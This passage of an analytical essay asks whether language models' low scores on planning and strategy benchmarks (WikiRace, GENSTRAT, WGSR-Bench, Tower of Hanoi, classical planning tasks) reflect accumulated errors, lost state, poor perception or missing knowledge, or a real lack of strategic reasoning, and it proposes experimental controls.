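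This is a weak test of the formula, though. The accuracy figures appear only in the discussion of the results, without a supporting table or any indication of which models they cover. "Accuracy" may mean the share of questions answered correctly or the marks from a rubric, and neither necessarily multiplies from step to step as the chance of completing a plan does. Each step may also have been harder in the longer problems. The calculation therefore shows only that accumulated errors could explain the fall in accuracy.

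### Errors that cluster and errors that get fixed

In practice, errors tend to come in groups. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs in which models repaired software, operated computers or analysed scientific data. The software and computer runs had labels marking every step as correct or incorrect. In the software runs, 3.0% of the steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of those that followed a wrong one. In the computer runs, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

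When errors cluster, more runs can finish without a mistake than the average error rate suggests, and more can contain many mistakes. With the software figures, about 4.8% of steps would be wrong in the long run. If those errors were independent, 23% of 30-step runs would contain no mistake, but with the clustering, 40% would.

Errors may cluster because some tasks are harder than others, so the clusters don't prove that one error causes the next. Sinha and colleagues tested the causal claim. They gave models a dictionary that matched words to numbers, named one word per turn, and asked for a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. The researchers then changed a chosen share of the models' earlier answers to errors. At turn 100, models added less accurately when their history contained more errors, even though they got credit for adding correctly to a wrong total.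 Even very large models such as Kimi K2, which were nearly perfect with an error-free history, got worse when the history contained errors.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did much better. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 were unaffected by errors in their history. In a related test with all the additions in a single turn, GPT-5 could chain 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, which implies about one error in 10,000 steps. At that rate, it would complete a 361-step plan, the longest in WGSR-Bench, without an error 96% of the time. If a model this reliable does badly at a long strategy game, errors in very simple steps are unlikely to be the reason. *LEAD* (2026) nonetheless argues that models need to break long puzzles into parts to carry out the steps reliably, even when each step is simple.

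Planners can also correct their mistakes, which the formula ignores. If the planner with 99% accuracy caught and repaired 70% of its errors, 64% of 150-step plans would succeed instead of 22%. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, agents that had made a mistake still solved the task 30.5% of the time. The rate was 72% in software work but only 19% in computer use. Software agents overlooked their first mistake more often, but they found out about the problem when tests failed. Computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong but couldn't fix it.

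Mistakes in a strategic plan rarely produce a signal as clear as a failing software test. The battery company's manager waits years to learn whether an investment was wise, and nothing flags an omission from a written brief, the most common failure in MA-Bench.

### Losing track of the state

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the length of a task from the inefficiency of the agent. They measured length as the fewest actions needed to complete the task. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200, for example, takes at least eight actions, so it counts as an eight-step task even if an agent clicks the wrong button 50 times.

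In a study of more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 variants and Claude models, planning errors and forgotten constraints made up a growing share of failures as tasks got longer. The runs covered websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. The researchers lengthened tasks either by adding necessary steps or by joining several tasks together, and used a language model to sort the failures into seven categories.

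This shows which problems become more common, but not how much of the decline each one causes. The categories overlap, so a run can count as both a planning error and a case of forgetting, and a forgotten constraint may cause a bad plan. The researchers checked the judge against human labels on only 40 runs. Joining tasks also lowers scores even when the agent forgets nothing, since an agent that completes each of three independent tasks 80% of the time would complete all three only 51% of the time.

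A more direct test is to give the model the correct state and see how much it improves. The addition experiment did this for a very simple task by correcting the model's history. For a harder task, the best evidence is that GPT-6 Astra did much better on ARC-AGI-3 when the harness preserved the model's earlier reasoning.

### A race through Wikipedia

*LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues, February 2026) examines missing knowledge and the failure to revise a plan. It uses a popular game in which the player follows links to get from one Wikipedia page to another, such as from "Banana" to "Ferrari". At each step, the model sees the current page's title, the target, the pages visited so far and up to 50 links, and picks one link. It has 30 steps to reach the target. The shortest route is three or four links for easy pairs, five or six for medium pairs and seven or eight for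 hard ones.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 96.0% | 69.8% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 95.0% | 66.0% | 23.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91.5% | 56.0% | 18.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 91.0% | 54.7% | 17.0% |
| GPT-5 | 92.5% | 60.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.0% | 50.7% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 84.5% | 39.3% | 7.0% |

*LLM-WikiRace*, the benchmark's ICML entry, also gives 29% as the best score on the hard level. No results seem to have been published for the leading models of late 2026.

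Unlike the wargame figures, these scores fall much too fast to fit a constant error rate. Gemini 3.1's 96% on easy pairs implies a success rate of about 98.8% per link of the shortest route. At that rate it would score 92% on hard pairs, but it scored 29%. Either each choice is harder on the hard pairs, or the models are worse at recovering from wrong turns.

The choices are probably harder, because a page seven or eight links away tends to be obscure, with few other pages linking to it. One hard target was Rojhuwas, a village in the Indian state of Haryana. Gemini 3 correctly identified the village's district and subdistrict and reached their pages within eight steps, but then used most of its remaining moves going back and forth between them. It apparently couldn't identify which page contained the link to the village.

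**Testing knowledge separately.** To measure this kind of knowledge, the researchers showed models 1,000 pairs of pages and asked whether one page in each pair linked directly to the other. Among models without reasoning training, those that did better on this quiz generally did better at the game. Reasoning models had success rates up to 20 percentage points higher than other models with similar knowledge. Ziomek and colleagues call this difference the "planning gap" and suggest that reasoning training improves planning.

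The gap is good evidence that performance depends on more than knowledge, but planning may not explain the whole gap. In the quiz, the model has to recognise a link, while in the game it has to come up with pages that might lead to the target. Reasoning models could be better at recalling such pages when they have time to reason. GPT-5 Mini, a reasoning model, showed no gap.

Gemini 3 revisited a page in 86% of hard games and won only 10% of those. It won every hard game in which it didn't revisit a page. Claude Opus 4.5 revisited pages in 92% of hard games. The paper's main text gives its win rate in these games as 1%, but an appendix gives 12%, the figure that fits its overall score of 18%.

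In nearly all the loops that the researchers examined, the model's reasoning mentioned the repetition, yet the model often kept alternating between neighbouring pages. In one easy game, Gemini 3 went from "Parthenon" to "Athens" at step 9 and again at step 15, with much the same justification both times. At step 26 its reasoning identified the loop, and it tried "Ephesus" instead and went on to win. The models that kept choosing the same deck in Earthborne Rangers may have had a similar tendency not to explore.

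However, loops are partly a result of losing. A losing game lasts longer, which leaves more time to revisit a page, and going back after a wrong turn is sometimes the right move. The harness may also encourage repetition. Its prompt lists the pages visited but apparently not the model's earlier reasoning, so at each visit the model has to work out again why "Athens" looked promising. Showing the model its earlier reasoning and the results would help distinguish a failure to revise its plan from a loss of memory.

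The human results come from a public daily version of the game. People reached the target 98.5% of the time, while Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 reached it every time on the same pairs. People also took, on average, at least one more unnecessary step than any of these models. But the daily pairs were easier than even the benchmark's easy set, the players varied in skill, and players could see all the links on a page. Nobody seems to have tested people on the hard pairs, so a 29% success rate on those pairs could be well below or well above the human level.

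The software also gave the models some hidden help by keeping only the 50 links closest to the target on pages with more than 50. When it instead kept one of the best links and chose the rest at random, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on the hard tasks fell from 10% to 3%, but most models' scores barely changed.

### Games built to be hard in different ways

In the Wikipedia game, distance and obscurity probably increase together. *GENSTRAT* makes such causes easier to separate by measuring what is hard about each game before any language model plays it. Its generator creates two-player card games by randomly choosing the deck, the hand sizes, the order of betting rounds and auctions, and the conditions that trigger special events. Automatic checks reject games that last too long, favour one seat or contain rules that never apply. Of 12,351 candidates, 2,000 passed, and the researchers chose 50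 that were as different from one another as possible.

Simple programs then play each game many times to measure five properties:

- the number of different situations a player can face
- how much the best action depends on what happens later in the deal
- how much it depends on who the opponent is
- how much a player gains by planning around their own cards
- how costly it is to choose an action slightly different from the best one

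An earlier version of *GENSTRAT* used six measures and nine models, so the list is partly a matter of judgment. The current version was first posted in May 2026 and later extended with models from September. It has 12 models and more than 40,000 matches. GPT-6 Astra came first, but its lead over GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro was too small to be certain.

The gap between the top six models and the bottom three widened most in games where the best action depended more on later events. It was 1.9 chips per game larger in the third of games with the most such dependence than in the third with the least. When games were ranked by the number of possible situations instead, the difference was 1.7 chips. The gap shrank in games where more depended on the opponent. Some of the widening comes from higher stakes. On the eight hardest games, the gap between the best and worst models was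 1.7 times the gap over all 50 games, but adjusting for payoff size reduced this to 1.35 times.

All of these games are short because the generator rejects any game in which random players average more than ten moves each. Models therefore have little time to forget anything or accumulate errors, so the results are fairly specific to looking ahead. Weaker models lose more ground when a decision depends on what comes later, even in games that last only a few moves.

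The researchers solved 27 of the games by computer, so they could also compare many decisions with perfect play. The best models chose an optimal action 98% of the time in the easiest third of games and 93% in the hardest third. At those rates, the chance of making ten optimal decisions in a row falls from 82% to 48%. Harder decisions can therefore produce a decline that looks like an effect of length. Astra was an exception, staying at 98.6% or above in every third. But most of the hardest games were too large to solve, so the figures for that third come from only two of its 16 games.

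In another experiment, models played against programs with fixed strategies, and in some matches the prompt described the program's strategy in full. In five solved games, the researchers scored play from 0 (the worst possible response to the program) to 1 (the best). GPT-5.4 scored 0.81 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.71 without the description, and both scored about 1 with it, so they could work out the reply once they knew what the opponent would do. Even an ideal player would do worse without the description, so the lower scores don't necessarily reveal a flaw in planning.

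*GENSTRAT* can't test whether models revise a failing strategy over time, because they remember nothing from one deal to the next.

### Which causes would slow people down too?

The gap between experts and models can widen on longer plans even if models have no special problem with length, because people make small errors too. Suppose an expert completes 90% of 75-step plans and a model completes 65%. If each has a constant error rate per step, the expert will complete 79% of 170-step plans and the model 38%, so the gap will grow from 25 points to 41.

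The other causes can also affect people, but perhaps to different degrees. To find out, researchers could change one thing at a time for both groups:

| Possible cause | What to change | Likely effect on people |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulated errors | Add more steps of equal difficulty | Scores fall, more slowly for experts |
| Lost track of the state | Show the correct state before each step | A large gain if they had no board or notes |
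| Failure to revise | Point out that the plan has failed | Some gain, since people also persist with bad plans |
| Missing knowledge | Supply the relevant facts | A large gain for novices |

Sinha and colleagues point out that people usually get better at a task as they repeat it, whereas the non-reasoning models in their experiment got worse. But they didn't test people, and someone adding up numbers for 100 turns might also get worse as they tired.

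The hard Wikipedia pairs would be a good first test of these explanations. People and models could play each pair with and without a list of the pages that link to the target. If the list removed most of the models' failures, missing knowledge would be the main cause. If the models kept circling between the same pages while people found another route, failure to revise their plans would be a better explanation.

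## Does a low score show that a model lacks strategic reasoning?

In the policy test of WGSR-Bench, GPT-4.1 scored 60.0 and elite wargamers scored 92.3. It is tempting to conclude that language models can't reason strategically, but that conclusion needs four premises:

- The task requires strategic reasoning.
- The model failed because it lacked that reasoning.
- The test brought out the best the model could do.
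- What is true of the tested model is true of language models in general.

If the four premises are independent and each has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is about 41%. A false premise would make the low score weak evidence that the model can't reason strategically, but it wouldn't prove that the model can.

### Does the task require strategy?

If a test measures strategic reasoning, better strategists should score higher on it. On the policy questions in WGSR-Bench, elite players beat professionals by 11.6 points, and professionals beat ordinary players by 35.7. On the opponent questions, however, elite players did no better than professionals. Those questions may well require some understanding of opponents, but they don't seem to measure what separates elite players from professionals.

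A task can also require many things besides strategy. To win the hard Wikipedia races, a model had to guess which pages might link to a small Indian village, so even a brilliant planner would lose if they had never heard of the village's district.

### Competence and performance

Psychologists have long faced a similar problem when they compare adults with infants or animals. Their solution is to distinguish competence, which is what a system knows, from performance, which is what it does when tested. For example, an English speaker who accidentally says "swimmed" still knows the right word. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies this distinction to machines.

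When researchers show babies an object that seems to float without support, the babies stare at it for longer, as if surprised. They apparently know that objects fall, but they drop even their favourite toys because they can't control their hands well, which makes it look as if they know nothing about gravity.

A fairer test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees may have the wrong vocal tract for English, so researchers taught sign language to one called Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Because signing doesn't require speech, this was stronger evidence that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language than a failure to speak English would have been.

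Firestone draws three guidelines from research on image recognition, and all of them carry over to planning:

- **Limit machines as people are limited.** DeepMind did this when it made AlphaStar move its view around the map.
- **Limit people as machines are limited.** Some image-recognition programs label meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. But the programs have to choose from a fixed list of labels, and people who had to choose from such labels agreed with them more often than chance would predict. In the supply problem, a human commander could likewise work from text alone and remember nothing overnight except written notes.
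- **Adapt the task to each side.** The commander could get a map and the model a list of coordinates.

The distinction between competence and performance is harder to apply to planning than to vision, because memory and attention are arguably part of planning. A commander who forgets yesterday's raid and sends trucks to a closed bridge has planned badly, even if they can explain what a raid does. If every such lapse counts only as a performance problem, almost no failure could show a lack of competence. Which lapses to excuse depends on the claim being tested. An army deciding whether a model can replace a planner should count them all, but a scientist should try to remove them when testing whether the model understands delayed rewards.

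### Misreading the map

The policy questions in WGSR-Bench come with a picture of a map, so a model may choose badly because it has misread where the units are. Such errors are still common. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, and a model judge attributed 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path in an image (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Both are easy to make on a WGSR-Bench map, which shows many tanks on a grid of hexagons.

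A second judge put the share at 72% and agreed with the first on the cause in 84% of cases, but human annotators did not validate the labels. The 73% also depends on the choice of questions. About 58% include an image, and the researchers kept only questions that at least one model got wrong. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 visual questions chosen to be easy for people, also found consistent weaknesses.

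People and models do well on different kinds of tasks. On the candidate questions for *Humanity's First Exam*, people were most accurate on vision and least accurate on mathematics and step-by-step procedures, while models showed the reverse order. If a wargame question combines map reading with logic, a model could therefore fail at the map reading, which people find easy.

A hypothetical calculation shows how much misreading the map could lower a model's score. Suppose a good answer requires reading the map correctly and then choosing a good move, and elite players do each of these 96% of the time. They would answer 92% of questions well. A model that chooses moves just as skilfully but reads only 62.5% of the maps correctly would answer 60% well. The elite players and GPT-4.1 scored roughly 92 and 60 on the benchmark, although those scores are a judge's marks, not percentages of correct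 answers. In the benchmark's separate test of reading the situation, the best model scored 58.2.

Longer reasoning may not help when a model's problem is vision. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its reliability rose by 42.4 points on mathematics and procedures but only 3.1 points on vision. If a model's wargame score barely improves with longer reasoning, the score may be limited by the model's vision rather than its strategic reasoning.

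However, problems with perception can't explain every low score. DeepSeek R1 and V3 accept only text, and they trailed ordinary players by about 29 points or more on the opponent questions. The models also received the battery simulation and Earthborne Rangers as text. A researcher could measure how much map reading matters in WGSR-Bench by repeating the questions with every unit's position described in words.

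### Did the test bring out the model's best?

One failure can't show that a model lacks an ability, although one success can show that it has the ability. For example, changing only the harness raised GPT-6 Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3 from 62.7% to 99.9%.

Near-identical questions help show whether a model lacks an ability or applies it unreliably. Kelly and colleagues arranged their questions in groups of four that test the same skill with different details, and ran each question six times. A model that lacked the skill would tend to fail all four. But among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the groups with any failure had failures on just one question. Gemini 4 Carbon had an estimated 80.5% chance of answering all four questions correctly four times each, close to the 77.4% expected if failures on different questions were unrelated. Failing one question therefore did little to predict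 failing the others.

The failures weren't purely random, though. About half of the lost reliability came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and different models often failed the same question. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant and rarely failed the other three.

To apply this method to planning, a researcher could write four versions of the supply problem with different names and numbers but the same best plan. A model that repairs the bridge in three versions and hauls in the fourth can work out the answer but doesn't do so reliably. A model that hauls in all four is more likely to lack that ability.

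Nobody can prove that a model's score is the best it can get, because a different prompt might always raise it. But this objection gets weaker as more attempts to raise the score fail. GPT-5 still trailed the lighter models at the battery company after being given a clearer statement of the goal, and the models of July 2026 still fell well short of the human score in Earthborne Rangers after being given expert advice.

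### The case for a real deficit

*Theory Is All You Need* (Felin and Holweg, 2024) gives a reason to expect models to fail at strategy in particular. Language models learn statistical patterns from existing text and use them to predict the next word, so their output is largely backward-looking and imitative. People can form causal theories that let them believe something the existing data don't support, which Felin and Holweg call a data-belief asymmetry. They can then run experiments to produce new data. The paper's main example is heavier-than-air flight. A long record of failures made flight look unlikely, but an inventor with a theory of what keeps a wing in the air could work out what to try next.

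Companies may gain an advantage in the same way, by acting on a theory that their rivals' data don't yet support. If Felin and Holweg are right, a model would tend to recommend strategies that have usually worked, which rivals can also see.

They support the contrast by comparing how people and models learn language. In early 2024, the largest models learned from an estimated 13 trillion tokens, which are roughly words. A child hears about 36.5 million words in five years, around 350,000 times fewer. This is good evidence that people and models learn differently, but weaker evidence about what models can do once they have learned.

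Some test results, such as GPT-5's neglect of the battery company's new product, fit the theory well. In about 8% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, the model accepted a false premise or gave the textbook answer to a familiar puzzle whose details had changed. The editors' essay *Can AI Do Strategy?* also describes causal reasoning as a significant limitation of AI, though it says models are comparable to experienced professionals at producing plausible strategic options.

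The failures also persist when the test conditions change. GPT-5 and o3 still neglected the new product when the company couldn't fire them, and more elaborate harnesses didn't help Gemini 3.1 Pro or Kimi K3 with their hardest text games. As with Nim Chimpsky, each fair change to the test that doesn't help is more evidence that the deficit is real.

This argument has several good replies. Predicting text well may require some grasp of causes, since a model that understands why bridges collapse can better predict a report about one. Developers also now train models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, so imitation is only part of their training. *Strategy Science* accepted Felin and Holweg's paper in September 2024, the same month OpenAI introduced o1, its first model trained this way. Models have since contributed to new knowledge. Kelly and colleagues mention one example,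 formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. But a proof checker gives quick, certain feedback, which strategists never get.

Most of the low scores also come from tests that don't require a new theory. In the supply problem, the rules are given and arithmetic is enough. ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to requiring one, because players have to work out hidden rules by experiment, and scores on it rose from under 1% within six months.

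The comparison may also overstate human ability. Csaszar and colleagues describe human foresight as "notoriously limited", and most people who bet against the evidence are presumably wrong. Firestone warns against comparing people at their best with machines in poor conditions.

A recurring failure might also come from a habit rather than a missing ability. A model could have learned to avoid spending that brings no early return, and would then underinvest under many prompts. GPT-5.2 came first in the battery simulation's basic mode, so not all language models neglect new products. Allen and McDonald cite Felin and Holweg when discussing both success and failure. They present some models' success in an unfamiliar simulation as a hint that AI can reason about new situations, and the later models' neglect of the new product as a sign of backward-looking choices.

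### What survived of "The Illusion of Thinking"

A 2025 dispute over puzzles shows how hard it can be to find the cause of a failure. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models increasingly large versions of four puzzles. In one of them, Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the puzzle with five disks, but the models began to fail at seven or eight, and beyond that their accuracy fell to nearly zero. They also reasoned less as the puzzles approached the size at which their accuracy collapsed. Giving them the solution method didn't help.

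*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written mostly by Claude Opus, attributed the low scores to flaws in the tests. The long Tower of Hanoi solutions risked exceeding the models' output limits, and some River Crossing puzzles had no solution. In the Blocks World puzzles, the prompt asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than an ordinary one, although the researchers accepted any valid answer.

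Output limits explain little of the collapse. An early draft of Lawsen's comment assumed that models wrote out the whole list of moves at every step, which would have exhausted their limit at about seven disks. The corrected version allows ten tokens per move, so eight disks take about 2,550 tokens, or 4% of the 64,000 available, and even 12 disks would fit. Lawsen then argued that models choose to stop early, and quoted one that did. But Shojaee and colleagues replied that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40. Choosing to save space does not explain an illegal move. They also removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks.

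Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the explanation directly in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the current position. The model still failed at around eight disks. Two copies working together did worse, and often moved disks back and forth without breaking a rule.

An early mistake can still come from a small chance of error on each move that adds up over an attempt. If half of all attempts go wrong within 40 moves, the error rate is about 1.7% per move, and only about 1% of attempts would reach move 255 without an error. This account doesn't fit every result, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12.

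Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. They were very accurate, though there were too few trials for firm statistics. The program is a standard textbook exercise, so writing it may take little more than recall. But the result helps explain why supplying the method made no difference, since the models probably knew it already and had trouble carrying it out move by move.

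The criticism that some puzzles were impossible was right. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. With six or more pairs, a boat for three people can't get everyone across. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those puzzles but pointed out that models mostly failed from three pairs upwards, and the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves to solve.

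The number of moves was a poor guide to difficulty when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions of the river-crossing puzzle. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four, but it had the most trouble with four or five pairs in a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work.

The dispute produced good evidence that several models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a long, exact procedure without tools. It produced much less evidence of a general limit on reasoning, and almost none about strategic ability. Tower of Hanoi has no opponent or uncertainty, and anyone who knows the method never has to compare plans.

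### From "cannot plan" to rivalling planning programs

Researchers have also argued for years that language models cannot plan at all. Their evidence often came from problems that specialised planning programs solve, such as finding a series of truck journeys that delivers every package. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, repeated the comparison with newer models. They published their results in November 2025 and later added Gemini 3.1 Pro.

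The researchers generated 45 new tasks for each of eight kinds of problem from an international planning competition, 360 in all. The models received a formal description of each task and had one attempt, without tools. A separate program checked every step of their plans, and any valid plan counted, however long. The researchers also disguised every task by replacing the names of actions and objects with random strings. This makes no difference to planning programs, which don't use the meanings of words.

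| | Standard tasks solved | Disguised tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planning program) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planning program) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planning program) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

The earlier papers may well have been right about the models they tested, since GPT-3.5 solved nothing here either, but they were wrong to generalise to all language models. GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps for an elevator problem, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models necessarily fail on long plans.

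Replacing familiar words with random names made GPT-5 lose a quarter of the tasks it had solved, so it relied partly on those words. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 14 tasks. Its reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the eight kinds of problem despite the new names, and past exposure could have helped it with those. But it lost seven tasks among those four kinds and seven among the other four, so recognition doesn't seem to explain why it lost so few.

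Gemini's lead of 11 standard tasks is less secure, because it depends on the mix of problems. Gemini solved 44 of the 45 tasks about making and serving sandwiches for children with allergies, while the planning program Scorpion Maidu solved 23. Without those tasks, Scorpion Maidu would lead 211 to 201. It also solved 31 tasks about coordinating planetary rovers, while Gemini solved 16.

Models still differ widely on other planning tests. In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), where models must find and combine tools from a very large collection, Gemini 3.1 Pro was 77% accurate. Most of the others scored below 60%, and two small open-weight models scored zero. An average over all these models would be a poor measure of the best one.

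The results refute the claim that language models cannot plan, but they don't show that models are good at strategy. In the competition's problems, the planner knows every fact at the start, every action works as described, and there is no opponent.

### High scores need the same checks

Similarly, a high score shows that a model reasons strategically only if the task requires strategy and the model succeeded by using it.

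Fresh tasks and new names reduce the effect of contamination by making memorised answers less useful, but a model may still recognise the type of problem, as Gemini did. Making this less likely in the battery simulation would mean changing the structure of the case as well as the company's name.

Scores may reflect differences in speed and computing power. Firestone notes that game-playing machines may benefit from fast calculation and superhuman reaction times. Corrêa and colleagues gave their planning programs 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task, and the programs typically ran for seconds on a single processor core, while the language models needed clusters of specialised chips. If both had the same energy budget, the ranking might well reverse. Time pressure may also have lowered the human score in the Air Force's DASH-3 experiment.

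Both scores are narrow measures of strategic reasoning. GPT-6 Astra's perfect scores in Earthborne Rangers depended on one exceptionally strong card, and the DASH-3 percentages counted any viable plan, even one far from the best.

Average scores can hide occasional lapses, which matter in a campaign that one blunder can lose. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Claude Opus 5.5 answered 91.2% of questions correctly on a single try, but its estimated chance of answering all four questions in a group correctly four times each was only 63.0%. People have lapses too. They answered 90.8% of the benchmark's original questions correctly, but each person saw a question only once, so their consistency across repeated tries is unknown.

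People in a study can also perform below their ability. An unwieldy briefing like the one in DASH-3 can make an officer look like a bad planner, just as a poorly designed harness can make a model look like one.

### Controls for both conclusions

Many of the same controls would make either conclusion more convincing:

| Control | Other explanation for a low model score | Other explanation for a high model score |
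|---|---|---|
| Describe the position in words and on a map | The model misread the map | People had the less convenient format |
| Change the names, numbers and structure | One wording confused the model | The model had seen the answer |
| Run each problem several times, and report the average and the spread | The model had a rare lapse | The researchers reported a lucky run |
| Prepare both sides thoroughly, and report what helped | The harness held the model back | The people had poor materials or little practice |
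| Tell both sides how the scoring works | The model pursued another goal | The people pursued another goal |
| Vary the time and computing limits | The model ran out of space | The model won through speed |
| Have experts and simple scripts try every problem | The problem has no solution | The problem needs no strategy |
| Test several current models | The chosen model was weak | One model was exceptional |

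None of these would directly test Felin and Holweg's theory. A direct test would need a problem in which past experience is misleading and a causal clue points to the right choice. In a new version of the supply problem, the briefing could report that nine out of ten repaired bridges collapsed under loaded trucks and mention, in a separate document, that those bridges were timber, while this one is steel. The commander could spend half a day driving a loaded truck across before committing to the repair. If expert planners usually ran the test and models usually hauled, and the difference remained under the controls in the table, that would be much better evidence of a specific deficit than a low total score.
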